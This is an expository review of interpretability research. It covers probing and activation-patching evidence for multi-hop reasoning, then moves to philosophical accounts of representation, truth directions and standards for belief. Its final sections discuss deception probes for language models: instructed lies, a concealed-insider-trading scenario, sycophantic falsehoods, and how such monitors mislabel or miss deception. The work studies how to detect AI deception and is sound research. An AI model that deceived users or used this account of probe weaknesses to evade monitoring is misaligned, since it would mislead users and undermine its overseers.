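Linear probes consistently recovered all four people in a chain (three bridge entities and the answer) only from the last token of the prompt. Yao and colleagues then replaced the last token's activation, one layer at a time, with the activation from a question in which only one of the four people was different. For example, two questions might have different first people but share the other three. Swapping activations between them should interfere with the answer only at layers before the network has identified the second person, since it no longer uses the first after that.

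The results matched this prediction. A different first person lowered the probability of the correct answer most in layer 1 and little in later layers, a different second person mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and the other two mattered later still. This experiment shows in which layers the network uses each person. However, Yao and colleagues measured only the fall in the correct answer's probability, and did not check whether the network switched to the answer that the new person implied.

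Shallower networks gave further support. On a smaller version of the task, networks with two, three, four and five layers scored 25%, 38%, 83% and 95% on four-step questions, while three layers were enough for 96% on two-step questions. Yao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of layers for $k$ steps, assuming that attention does not depend on the person named in the question:

$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

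Here $p$ is the number of bits of precision, $d$ is the width of the network and $H$ is the number of attention heads. The bound is far too loose to explain these results. With 16 bits, a width of 768 and 12 heads, it does not require a second layer until $k$ exceeds about 1.2 million.

### A bridge entity that the network cannot always use

A network can identify the right bridge entity and have learned the second fact, yet still fail to combine them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer network on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. The two-step training questions used 95% of these facts, and the network learned the other 5% only as single facts.

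The network eventually answered new two-step questions perfectly when both facts came from the 95%. It also improved on questions whose first fact came from the 5%. When the second fact came from the 5%, accuracy stayed near chance, although the network had learned that fact.

Each question listed an entity, followed by a first and a second relation. When Zhang and colleagues applied the network's output layer to intermediate activations, they found strong evidence of the bridge entity at the first relation's token by layer 5. To test whether the network used this entity, they replaced the activation at that token with one from a different fact that led to the same entity. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong. Later, the network could still answer correctly after the replacement, and it did so more often as its accuracy on new questions rose. Replacing the activation with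 noise lowered accuracy, so the network was still using information from that position.

The activation at the first relation's token cannot depend on the second relation, which comes later, so it is the same whether or not the network can finish the question. No probe at that token, however accurate, could distinguish the two cases.

Zhang and colleagues trace the failure to the way the network learns single facts. When it answers a one-step question, the answer is already present by layer 5, and the upper layers only pass it on. Consistent with this, a linear map from layer 5 predicted the final activation almost perfectly on one-step questions, but much less well on two-step questions. The upper layers learn to look up a fact from a bridge entity only if two-step training questions require it. Correcting such a fact in the lower layers might therefore fix the one-step answer but leave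 the two-step answer unchanged.

If this explanation is right, letting the second step reuse the layers that perform the first should help. Zhang and colleagues trained a *looped* network, which runs the same four layers twice. Its accuracy was 97% when only the second fact came from the 5%, and 84% when both did.

### When the answer is decodable before the bridge entity

Models trained on ordinary text do not always show the expected order. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Llama 3 8B on questions with two to four steps. They kept only questions where the model correctly answered both the whole question and every step.

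They used *Patchscopes* rather than trained probes. This method inserts an activation into a separate prompt that leads the model to describe the entity the activation carries. An entity counts as decodable if its name appears in the generated text. The table gives the average earliest layer at which the first bridge entity was decodable at the last token of the question's subject, and the same for the final answer at the last token of the question. The last column covers the Llama questions where both were decodable and gives the share in which the answer first became decodable at a strictly earlier layer than the bridge entity.

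| Steps | GPT-J: bridge | GPT-J: answer | Llama: bridge | Llama: answer | Llama: answer earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 | 4.61 | 10.11 | 37.2% |
| 3 | 3.60 | 5.05 | 4.08 | 4.64 | 46.0% |
| 4 | 5.37 | 9.47 | 5.61 | 4.24 | 69.8% |

On average, the answer came before the first bridge entity only in Llama's four-step questions. In three-step questions, it came before the second bridge entity in both models. Liu and colleagues report no inversion on two-step questions. This is true of the averages, but the order was inverted in more than a third of individual Llama questions.

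The earliest layer is an unreliable measure because a single chance match can determine it. Liu and colleagues warn that activations from early layers can produce random text that names a common country or city. They ran Patchscopes three times per question, so a name with an independent 1% chance of appearing in each generation would appear at least once across 32 layers in 62% of questions. They therefore repeated the analysis with only the tenth of generations most similar to the question. The inversion in four-step questions remained, but the gap shrank from 1.37 layers to 0.17 or 0.78, depending on the filter.

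If the inversions are real, they refute the rule that a bridge entity must become readable before the answer, but they do not show that the model skips the bridge entity. Suppose a direct association with the book's title gives "London" a slight lead at layer 4, "Mary Shelley" becomes readable at layer 6, and a lookup at layer 15 uses her name to supply most of the final probability of "London". The answer would be readable first, but replacing the name at layer 6 would still change it. Finding the bridge entity before the answer is no more conclusive, as with the argument about BERT's layers.

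Liu and colleagues propose that models recall later entities directly from context and that this early recall influences the answer. To test its influence, they replaced single activations with ones from a run with noise added to the subject. In GPT-J, replacing early-layer activations at the last tokens reduced the probability of the correct answer more than replacing them at the subject. In Llama, the last tokens mattered much less than the subject, so the interventions give early recall the least support in the model where the inversion was clearest. A better test would swap the bridge entity in the questions where the answer appears first.

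The training method also affects when an answer becomes readable, as Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) found for single facts in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?* When training rewarded only the output after the last loop, facts came close to their final readability after 2.0 to 6.8 loops. When training rewarded the output of every loop, with a separate readout for each, facts reached that point after the first loop.

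### Thought vectors

CODI, which uses six internal "thought" vectors instead of written reasoning, shows how far the time of decodability can differ from the time of use. In the two-step version of its task, the model receives three numbers and computes

$$s_2 = x_1 x_2 + 1 \qquad s_3 = s_2 x_3 + 1 \pmod{50}$$

Probes recover the intermediate result $s_2$ from all six vectors. To test whether the model uses this result, *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* takes pairs of problems with the same $x_3$ but different values of $s_2$, swaps the activation at one position, and counts how often the model gives the other problem's answer. A second experiment lets the answer token read only one position among the vectors and the markers around them.

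| Position | Answer follows the swap | Accuracy if only this position is readable |
|---|---|---|
| Marker before the vectors | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Vector 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
| Vector 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
| Vector 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| Vector 6 | 0% | 28% |
| Marker after the vectors | 0% | 4% |

The first marker matters because later vectors depend on it, although the answer token gets almost nothing from it directly. Swapping vector 5, by contrast, has almost no effect, yet the model is right 47% of the time when vector 5 is the only source available. The answer token can normally get $s_2$ from the earlier vectors, so changing one copy makes little difference. The failed swaps therefore do not show that the late vectors lack usable information.

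The swaps alone don't rule out that the activation carries the finished answer instead of $s_2$, because the two problems share $x_3$. A further experiment makes this unlikely. It gives the model a wrong $x_3$ and restores the correct activations at the vectors one position at a time. If a vector carried the finished answer, restoring its activation should recover the right answer, but it never does. Restoring the activation at the answer token after the second layer recovers the right answer every time. The vectors supply $s_2$, and the model combines it with $x_3$ at the end.

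This account does not extend to problems with four or more steps, where only the last one or two intermediate results are decodable. The paper attributes this to the arithmetic. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50, for example, leaves only five possible results, and 29 of the 49 possible multipliers lose some information. The final answer therefore depends mostly on the last few numbers, and the model can do well without following every step. On long problems modulo 41, where no multiplier loses information, accuracy fell sharply and even the last intermediate result was no longer decodable.

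### Steps that a model writes out

A model that writes out its reasoning might compute intermediate answers before it writes the first word. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, looked for such answers in problems like "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". They trained a separate linear probe for each token, layer and variable, then tested the probes on problems containing none of the sums from the training problems.

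Before Qwen2.5-7B wrote anything, the best probe identified B in 50.5% of problems and A in 17.9%. While the model wrote its solution, the accuracy for B rose to 100%. Across nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, the accuracy for B before they wrote anything ranged from 28.9% to 67.4%, below the 90% that Kudo and colleagues required to count a value as computed.

They conclude that the models have not derived an answer when they finish reading the problem. The threshold makes this sound more definite than it is, because 67.4% accuracy on a single digit is far above guessing. However, the early information does not seem specific to the task. In problems with an unnecessary third equation, probes identified its result in 43.7% of cases before the model wrote anything, nearly as often as the necessary value of B (47.7%). While the model was writing, accuracy rose to 100% for B but never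 exceeded 23.7% for the unnecessary value.

Kudo and colleagues also replaced the activations for one equation at a time, four layers at once, with those from a problem with different numbers. They kept the text written so far unchanged. In Qwen2.5-7B, replacing the activations for "B = 2 + 3" in the original problem had almost no effect on the "5" in the written solution, but replacing those for the model's own written copy of the equation changed it. In some other model families, replacing the activations in the original problem had a weak effect.

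The early trace of B is therefore decodable, but Qwen2.5-7B barely uses it after repeating the equation in its own output. The experiment can't show whether the model would use that trace if it had to answer immediately, without repeating the equation.

There can also be evidence for one link in a chain of inferences and none for the next. Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, used Qwen3-32B as a customer-service agent that looks up information by calling software tools. Their probe predicts whether the output of one call supplies an input to a later one. Its AUROC was 0.869, against 0.792 for a classifier given only the order of the calls. For indirect dependencies, which run through other calls, the probe scored 0.986 and the classifier 0.823.

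Sun and Kazakov then changed the activation at the earlier call in 80 pairs of cases. This shifted the probe's output at the later call by at most about 0.008, and the agent's next call never changed, so they claim only that the information propagates, not that it controls behaviour. The probe may detect a record of past calls rather than a plan, because it reads the activation at the end of each call, when the later call's inputs are already written.

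### An audit of one study

The second half of Massoli and colleagues' study tests more of the chain than most studies do. It examines a looped network that applies the same four layers six times. The network had learned 2,000 invented facts linking 200 entities through 10 relations. Each test question gives a starting entity and 10 relations, and training rewarded only the final answer.

Probes decoded each bridge entity at the token of the relation that leads to it. The entities became decodable in the order of the chain, often two or three per loop. At the start of a loop, Massoli and colleagues replaced the last entity that the probes could decode with confidence. The replacement was the corresponding entity from a source question that started elsewhere but had the same remaining relations. The swap changed only 199 of the 768 dimensions of one token's activation, the ones the probe uses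 to distinguish entities. As a control, they swapped 199 random dimensions and scaled the change to the same size.

| Start of loop | Last entity decoded | Source's answer after entity swap | Source's answer after random swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1st | 97.2% | 15.7% |
| 3 | 3rd | 94.3% | 18.8% |
| 4 | 5th or 6th | 79.1% | 9.9% |
| 5 | 8th | 88.4% | 20.8% |

The next table sets the study's evidence against the six claims from the start of this report.

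| Claim | Evidence | Does the evidence reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The probe predicts the entity on held-out data. | At the start of loop 3, the probes read the first three entities with confidence, but not the fourth, in 91.5% of test questions. | Yes |
| 2. The network made the information available. | Probes of the same kind could not read the later entities until later loops, although the question was the same. | Yes |
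| 3. The probe tracks the entity and not a confound. | Swapping in the same entity, reached through different relations, preserved the answer in at least 99.57% of cases. | Mostly |
| 4. The network uses the entity. | Entity swaps redirected the answer far more often than random swaps. | Yes, in one network |
| 5. The network uses each entity to find the next. | One loop after a swap, the probes read the source's next two entities in 81–98% of cases. | Partly |
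| 6. The network represents something about the world, or believes it. | The study did not test this. | No |

The verdict on claim 3 is only "mostly" because the source questions share their remaining relations with the base question, so the predicted answer is always the source's own answer. A swapped-in activation that already carried this answer would produce the same result. The timing makes this unlikely, since at the start of loop 2 the probes could decode only the first of ten entities, and after swaps in loops 1 to 4 the predicted answer almost never appeared before loop 5. A source question with different remaining relations would test this directly, because if the network applied the base question's relations to the new entity, its answer would usually be wrong for both questions.

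Claim 5 lacks the joint mediation test. None of the swaps held a later entity fixed while changing an earlier one, so the effect on the answer may not pass through every entity in between. The earlier entities remain decodable in this network after the later ones appear, so they could affect the answer by another route. In a second network, trained with a varying number of loops, the earlier entities fade. Massoli and colleagues performed the swaps only on the first network, so we don't know whether the second uses its bridge entities the same way.

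## From a probed feature to claims about representation, belief and deception

Massoli and colleagues' swaps are strong evidence that their network uses the entities their probes decode. But evidence that a network uses an activation may not settle what the activation represents. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from frogs. The optic tectum, a part of the frog's brain, responds to small, dark, moving spots, and this response leads the frog to snap at prey. Researchers have known this for decades but still debate whether the response represents "frog food" or "small moving object". In a pond the two usually coincide, so switching off the response would stop the hunting whichever one it represents.

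A direction that separates true statements from false ones raises the same problem. It might represent truth, what most people say, or the answer the model is about to give. The meaning of "represents" partly determines which of these a researcher can establish.

### Three concepts of representation

Baker and colleagues reviewed how neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers use the word, and grouped the uses under three concepts.

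| Concept | An internal state represents a feature if | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Representation as information | It varies with the feature | A correlation, or a probe of any kind |
| Representation as usable | Its information is relevant to the system's goals, or has a form that other parts could read, or both | A linear probe, plus assumptions about the goals and about what those parts can read |
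| Representation as used | It has a causal effect on later processing or behaviour | An intervention |

A successful probe by itself supports only the claim that the network's activations carry information about a feature. A linear probe can also support the claim that this information is usable, if later layers can read what the probe reads. No probe alone supports the claim that the network uses the information. If carrying information is enough for representation, then even the BERT with random weights that Méloux and colleagues probed represents the sentiment of film reviews.

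The concepts suit different purposes, so Baker and colleagues do not rank them. An engineer who wants to reuse a network's activations for a new task needs usable information, whether or not the network itself used it. Someone who wants to explain the network's answers needs evidence that the network used the information.

The concepts also differ in whether a representation can be wrong. Suppose a brain region responds identically to faces and to electrical sockets that look like faces. Under the first concept, its response represents "a face or something like a face" and is right both times. It misrepresents the socket only if we assume the region's task is to find faces. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) makes a similar point about Fred Dretske's concept of information. For Dretske, a state can carry the information that something is true only if it is true. If representing were the same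 as carrying information in this sense, nothing could represent a falsehood.

At a 2024 conference, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster which concept they had in mind when thinking about representations and which they applied in their publications. Some thought of representations as information the network uses but published claims about usable information, and nobody reported the reverse. This informal poll suggests how a chained inference can gain an unnoticed step. An author may write "represents" based on a linear probe, and a reader who thinks of representations in terms of use will conclude that the network uses the information.

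### Harding's criteria and tests

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes conditions that many philosophers accept and turns them into experiments. On her account, a network's activations represent a property of the input if they meet three criteria:

1. The activations carry information about the property. To test this, a researcher trains a probe and checks its predictions on held-out inputs.
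2. The network uses that information for its task. To test this, the researcher removes the information, leaves everything else in the activation alone, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way.
3. An activation can misrepresent the property. To test this, the researcher takes an input that the network handled wrongly, changes the activation to give the property its true value, and checks whether the output improves in the expected way.

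A reviewer of Harding's paper illustrated "the expected way" with an example. A model completing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing information about grammatical number changes this to 50% each, the model was using that information. If the model instead switches to 99% "was" and 1% "were", its output may be worse for the task, but the change is unrelated to grammatical number.

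For the third test, Harding imagines that BERT has learned to judge grammar and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." One possible explanation is that it mistakes "waltzes" for a verb. The researcher changes the activation until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If the explanation is right, BERT should now assign a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical.

Nobody knows in advance how the later layers read a property, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. Let $G$ be a set of successful probes that resemble what the later layers could do, for instance linear probes no larger than necessary. An intervention $a$ counts as reducing the information in an activation $h$ if, for every probe $g$ in $G$,

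$$H\big(g(a(h))\big) > H\big(g(h)\big)$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty in the probe's prediction. For a correction, every probe in $G$ must move closer to the true value. In both cases, probes for all other properties must give nearly the same predictions as before. No experiment can check every probe and every property, so Harding treats the tests as an ideal that real experiments approximate to different degrees.

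Like Canby and colleagues' measure of completeness, the inequality can reject a successful removal, because the probes may stay confident even when their predictions no longer depend on the input.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi restate the third criterion in a way that makes it easier to meet. In their version, the researcher copies information into an activation and checks whether the model responds as if its input had a property it lacks. The edits to the Othello network pass this test because they made the network produce moves for a board that differed from the real one. Harding's test also requires an error that the network makes without intervention.

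### Yetman's objection

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) keeps criteria much like Harding's first two but drops the third. Harding includes it because representations should help to explain a network's failures as well as its successes. Yetman replies that a representation's accuracy alone explains neither. A driver with a perfect map of Toronto who always aligns the compass backwards will reliably get lost, while a driver whose map is accurate only for highways will do as well as anyone on a trip that uses only highways.

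Both examples are consistent with the criterion, which requires only that an activation can be wrong. They are a bigger problem for the test, under which an activation is wrong only if correcting it improves the output. Correcting a side street on the second driver's map would not improve the trip, so by this test the map has no error there.

Harding could accept that result, because her criteria apply to one task at a time. Yetman also objects to applying them that way. Owning a map of Toronto explains why someone can get from any point in the city to any other. Saying only that the person has a map for the trip from Union Station to the Eaton Centre loses most of that explanation.

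Yetman proposes four conditions instead. A state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in circumstances do not disrupt it. Yetman considers the four conditions jointly sufficient but does not claim that they are all necessary.

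The disagreement affects how a researcher should word a result. Suppose changing a direction alters a model's answers to true-or-false questions but not its advice. The direction may represent truth for the question task under Harding's criteria, but Yetman's conditions would require effects on a wider range of behaviour that depends on truth.

### The state and what it represents

Both accounts separate a state inside the network from what the state represents, but interpretability papers often do not. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use "feature" both for a part of the network, such as a neuron or a direction, and for a property of the input, such as positive sentiment. Philosophers call the part of the network the *vehicle* and what it represents the *content*.

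Interventions act on a representation's vehicle, the activations that carry its content. If removing a direction from the activations changes the output, the direction has an effect, whatever it represents. Researchers name the content after the labels in their data, and two sets of labels with different meanings may agree on every example. Harding accepts that if two properties always occur together in a network's training data, there may be no fact about which one its activations represent.

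When the properties can occur separately, researchers can compare them. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, imagine a search for the brain's representation of how ripe an apple is. They define the *sensitivity* of a brain response $r$ to a feature $s$ as the share of the uncertainty about $s$ that the response removes:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{I(s;r)}{H(s)}$$

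If all the red apples in the experiment are ripe and all the green ones are unripe, a response to colour has the highest possible sensitivity to ripeness. The researcher can discover the mistake by adding a variety that is sometimes ripe while green. If $s$ is ripeness and $n$ is colour, a response that represents colour should then satisfy

$$I(s;r \mid n) = 0 \qquad I(n;r \mid s) > 0$$

Among apples of one colour, the response carries no information about ripeness. Among equally ripe apples, it still carries information about colour.

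A similar comparison for truth needs statements that separate truth from other properties a direction might represent. "Bats are blind" is false, but people often repeat it, so it helps separate truth from popularity. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a 2024 proposal that models learn from their training text to group truthful and untruthful personas. A direction could then represent "a reliable person would write this" instead of truth. A researcher could separate the two with false statements from reliable writers and true ones from unreliable writers.

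### The search for a truth direction

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, and called their paper "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying". Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the approach with a LLaMA model of 30 billion parameters. As Yetman recounts, their probes were 72.2–97.3% accurate on six sets of statements, but accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the same statements, sometimes to below chance.

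According to Williams and colleagues, this criticism led Marks and Tegmark to build new datasets and to test by intervention whether the directions they found affect a model's output. Their probes, which used the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, transferred across several factual subjects. *How High Is 0.6?* compares their results with those of classifiers given only the wording. Those classifiers are close to chance on most of the datasets, so the probes' success there does not come from vocabulary.

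In Llama-2-13B, a probe trained on statements such as "sixty is larger than fifty" was only 7% accurate on statements with "smaller", where guessing gives 50%. This is close to the result expected from a probe that detected whether the first number is larger, instead of whether the statement is true. Such a probe would get every "larger" statement right and every "smaller" statement wrong. In Llama-2-70B, accuracy on the "smaller" statements was 55%, barely better than guessing.

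Bürger and colleagues (2024) found a way to handle negation. They describe truth with two directions, one that works whatever the wording and one that reverses in negated statements. Leaving out everything else in the activation, this gives

$$h = \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\tau$ is $+1$ for true statements and $-1$ for false ones, and $p$ is $+1$ for affirmative statements and $-1$ for negated ones. The difference between the averages for true and false affirmative statements points along $t_G + t_P$. Applied to a negated statement, a probe with that direction gives the score

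$$\tau\, (t_G - t_P)^\top (t_G + t_P) = \tau\left(\|t_G\|^2 - \|t_P\|^2\right)$$

If $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$, the probe gets every negated statement wrong. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements in the training data, the $t_P$ terms cancel, and the difference between the averages points along $t_G$.

### Transfer between kinds of truth

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tests transfer more widely, using Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any of five types of truth (fictional, logical, empirical, ethical and definitional) worked well on the other four, but on only some of the earlier honesty benchmarks. Probes trained on sycophantic lies did not transfer to the five types of truth. Those trained on the "expectation inverted lying" dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five types, well below chance.

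A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on each. The paper concludes that general truth directions exist, and so do directions that work only in particular domains. Poor transfer between two probes does not rule out a shared direction. In Bürger and colleagues' model, if $t_G$ and $t_P$ have equal length, a probe trained on affirmative statements is perpendicular to one trained on negated statements, but $t_G$ still separates true from false statements of both kinds.

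A probe can work on every domain in its training data even if the network has no general representation of truth. Suppose the network stores truth about ethics along one coordinate and truth about fiction along another, and each coordinate stays at zero in the other domain. A probe that adds the two coordinates works on both domains, although the domains share no representation of truth. Training the probe without one domain and then testing it on that domain would help to distinguish this case from a general representation.

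The relation between types of truth also depends on the model's training. In base models, which have learned only to predict text, probes transferred much better between sycophantic lies and the five types than in chat models, and the directions were more alike. A truth probe tested on a base model may therefore fail on the chat model built from it.

### Instructions and harder questions

The instruction in a prompt also changes the direction a probe learns. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), with no instruction in the prompt, a probe trained on one set of arithmetic statements had an average AUROC of 0.96 on factual statements, while a probe trained on a second set transferred only weakly. When the prompt told the model to assess whether the statement was true, the two probes scored 1.0 and 0.96. Transfer to harder tasks still failed. With one of the instructions,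 a probe trained on one arithmetic task scored only 0.59 even on new examples of that task.

Probes may transfer better when the model is instructed to judge a statement because the model is then about to give a verdict, and the probe may detect that verdict instead of the statement's truth. The verdict and the truth agree whenever the model answers correctly.

Tiwari and colleagues describe experiments in which Long and colleagues (2025) told models to answer truthfully, told them to answer deceptively, or gave them no such instruction. Linear probes predicted the model's answer in all three conditions, most accurately around layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The activations related to truth also changed when the models were told to deceive.

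A probe trained only on deceptive prompts could be detecting either the truth or the model's answer. If the model always follows the instruction to lie, its answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe for one is a probe for the other with the sign flipped. Mixing equal numbers of truthful and deceptive prompts removes this correlation. If the probe still predicts the truth on the mixed data, it is not just detecting the model's answer.

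### Standards for belief

Even a direction that tracks truth under every instruction might not be a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for judging how closely an internal representation resembles a belief.

| Standard | What it requires | Evidence from truth probes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation tracks truth on matters where we expect the model to be right | Strong on simple facts, weak on harder tasks |
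| Coherence | Its values for related statements fit together | Good transfer to "and" and "or", mixed results on negation |
| Uniformity | It represents truth in the same way across subjects | Good transfer between some kinds of truth, poor transfer from sycophantic lies |
| Use | The model relies on it as one would expect of a belief | Interventions change answers to true-or-false questions |

A probe's accuracy is not enough to show that it tracks truth, because other properties correlate with truth in any limited dataset. Herrmann and Levinstein expect many structures in a network to be at least approximately coherent, so testing for coherence doesn't solve this problem. For example, a probe that tracks the contents of a consistent encyclopedia would classify either a statement or its negation as true, but not both.

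The evidence on coherence is also less complete than it looks. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained probes on simple statements in Llama-3.1-8B and applied them to statements joined by "and" or "or". The probes carried over to both, though they did better with "and" on three of the topics. But classifying combined statements correctly is different from assigning them coherent probabilities, which must satisfy

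$$P(\neg A) = 1 - P(A) \qquad P(A \wedge B) \le \min\big(P(A),\, P(B)\big)$$

Suppose a probe gives two true statements probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 and gives 0.8 to the claim that both are true. It classifies all three correctly, but its probabilities are incoherent, because two statements cannot be more likely to both be true than either one is to be true.

Uniformity matters most in practice because researchers want to know what a model believes about questions for which they have no labels, and they can trust a probe there only if the model represents truth the same way across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this standard departs from some popular accounts of belief, several of which do not require internal representations at all. On those accounts, a model with a different truth direction for every subject could still have beliefs, but a probe would not reliably find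 them.

The standard of use requires more than an effect on one answer. Suppose a researcher changes a model's activation so that the model rejects the statement "the pharmacy closes at six". If the change affected a belief, the model should also give different advice about when to collect a prescription. If only the true-or-false answer changes, the intervention may only have made the word "False" more likely. Tiwari and colleagues' ablations, which moved answers towards "False" whether or not the statement was true, fit that explanation.

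Herrmann and Levinstein treat all four standards as matters of degree, so the evidence can support calling a representation "somewhat belief-like" without settling whether the model has beliefs. The case for this description is currently strongest for simple factual statements. Baker and colleagues doubt that any amount of evidence about information, format and use would be enough to establish belief in the full sense, since a system could plausibly have representations of all three kinds without having a mind.

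### From instructed lies to deception

Williams and colleagues give the usual philosophical definitions. To deceive is to intentionally cause someone to form a false belief. To lie is to assert something false without believing it. People can deceive without lying, for example by leaving something out, and they can say false things without lying, as in jokes, fiction, role play and honest mistakes.

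Suppose a researcher tells a model to answer some questions honestly and others falsely, then trains a probe to tell the two kinds of response apart. Later the probe flags a response in ordinary use. The conclusion "this model is deceiving its user" needs several further claims:

1. The probe detects the lies in its training data, and not the instruction or the wording that came with them.
2. It also detects lies that nobody requested.
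3. Its flag on this response is not a false alarm.
4. The model believes that what it wrote is false.
5. The model wrote it in order to mislead the user.

*Rift* (2026) illustrates how easily the first claim can fail. The paper collected honest and lying responses from a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, about 12 facts each in geography, science and history. Probes trained on one subject separated lies from honest answers perfectly in the other two. But the lies in every subject followed the same template, and the paper notes that the probes may have learned the template. A stricter test, which the paper leaves to future work, would train probes on one format of deception and test them on another.

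The small number of facts also makes perfect scores weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. If a probe with a fixed threshold raised no false alarms on 12 honest responses, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 honest responses with no false alarms.

Labels based on instructions can also be wrong because a model may not follow the instructions. In Tiwari and colleagues' test, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct still gave the correct answer to 40% of the statements when told to deceive. If the training labels record the instruction instead of the answer, a probe learns to classify many correct answers as lies. When a user asks for a false answer and receives one, nobody is misled, so the response is closer to role play than to deception by the usual definitions.

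Some evidence suggests that probes trained on instructed lies can also detect other lies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) tested deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using training data that included contrasting instructions to be honest or dishonest. In tests that included a scenario where the model conceals insider trading, the AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive ones. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues called the results promising but insufficient for a robust defence.

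That false-alarm rate applies to conversations unrelated to deception. An honest response in a story about insider trading is much more similar to the deceptive responses than those conversations are, so the probe may flag it more often. As with rare harmful requests, even a false-alarm rate of 1% would make most flags wrong if only one response in 1,000 were deceptive.

Also, a probe that scores well in one scenario may fail in another. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports poor transfer from sycophantic lies to other kinds of falsehood. This matters because a model that flatters its users may produce falsehoods without any instruction to lie. A developer who needs to detect sycophancy should test for it directly.

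### Separating lies from mistakes and role play

Even if the flag is right that something about the response is false, the model may be mistaken rather than lying, and Harding's third test offers a way to check. If a model says that bats are blind because its activations misrepresent the matter, correcting those activations should also correct the answer. If the model is lying, its activations already represent the statement as false, so there is no error there to correct, and a truth probe should disagree with what the model wrote. This comparison is reliable only if the truth probe works on that subject and under that prompt.

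If the probe and the answer disagree, that would support the claim that the model has information it did not report, but it would not show why the model did not report it. A model playing a dishonest character in a story, like one trying to deceive the user, writes falsehoods while internally representing them as false. Williams and colleagues distinguish believing that a house is on fire from intending to set it on fire, and consider it an open question whether and how models make such distinctions internally. A probe that identifies the proposition "the user will believe this" would not show whether the model predicts that outcome or intends it.

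Interventions could provide some evidence that a model aims to deceive. If the model is trying to mislead the user about a price, changing its information about what the user knows should change which falsehood it tells, or whether it tells one. A model that is mistaken about the price has no such reason to change its answer. A model playing a deceptive character in a story might adapt in the same way as a deceiver, so the researcher would also have to show that the model is not treating the conversation as fiction.

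Even deliberate concealment may be harmless. Williams and colleagues imagine one mechanism that withholds the home addresses of public figures and another that withholds a possible diagnosis while directing someone with chest pain to emergency care. A probe for hidden information might flag both, although most people would want a model to keep these mechanisms.

Some researchers avoid questions about belief and intention by defining deception through its effects. On such a definition, a model deceives if it persistently gives misleading answers in situations where users predictably misunderstand them. A developer can test for this by studying what models write and what users come to believe. The probe then predicts misleading behaviour, and the developer can measure its accuracy directly, but its success is no longer evidence of what the model believes or intends.
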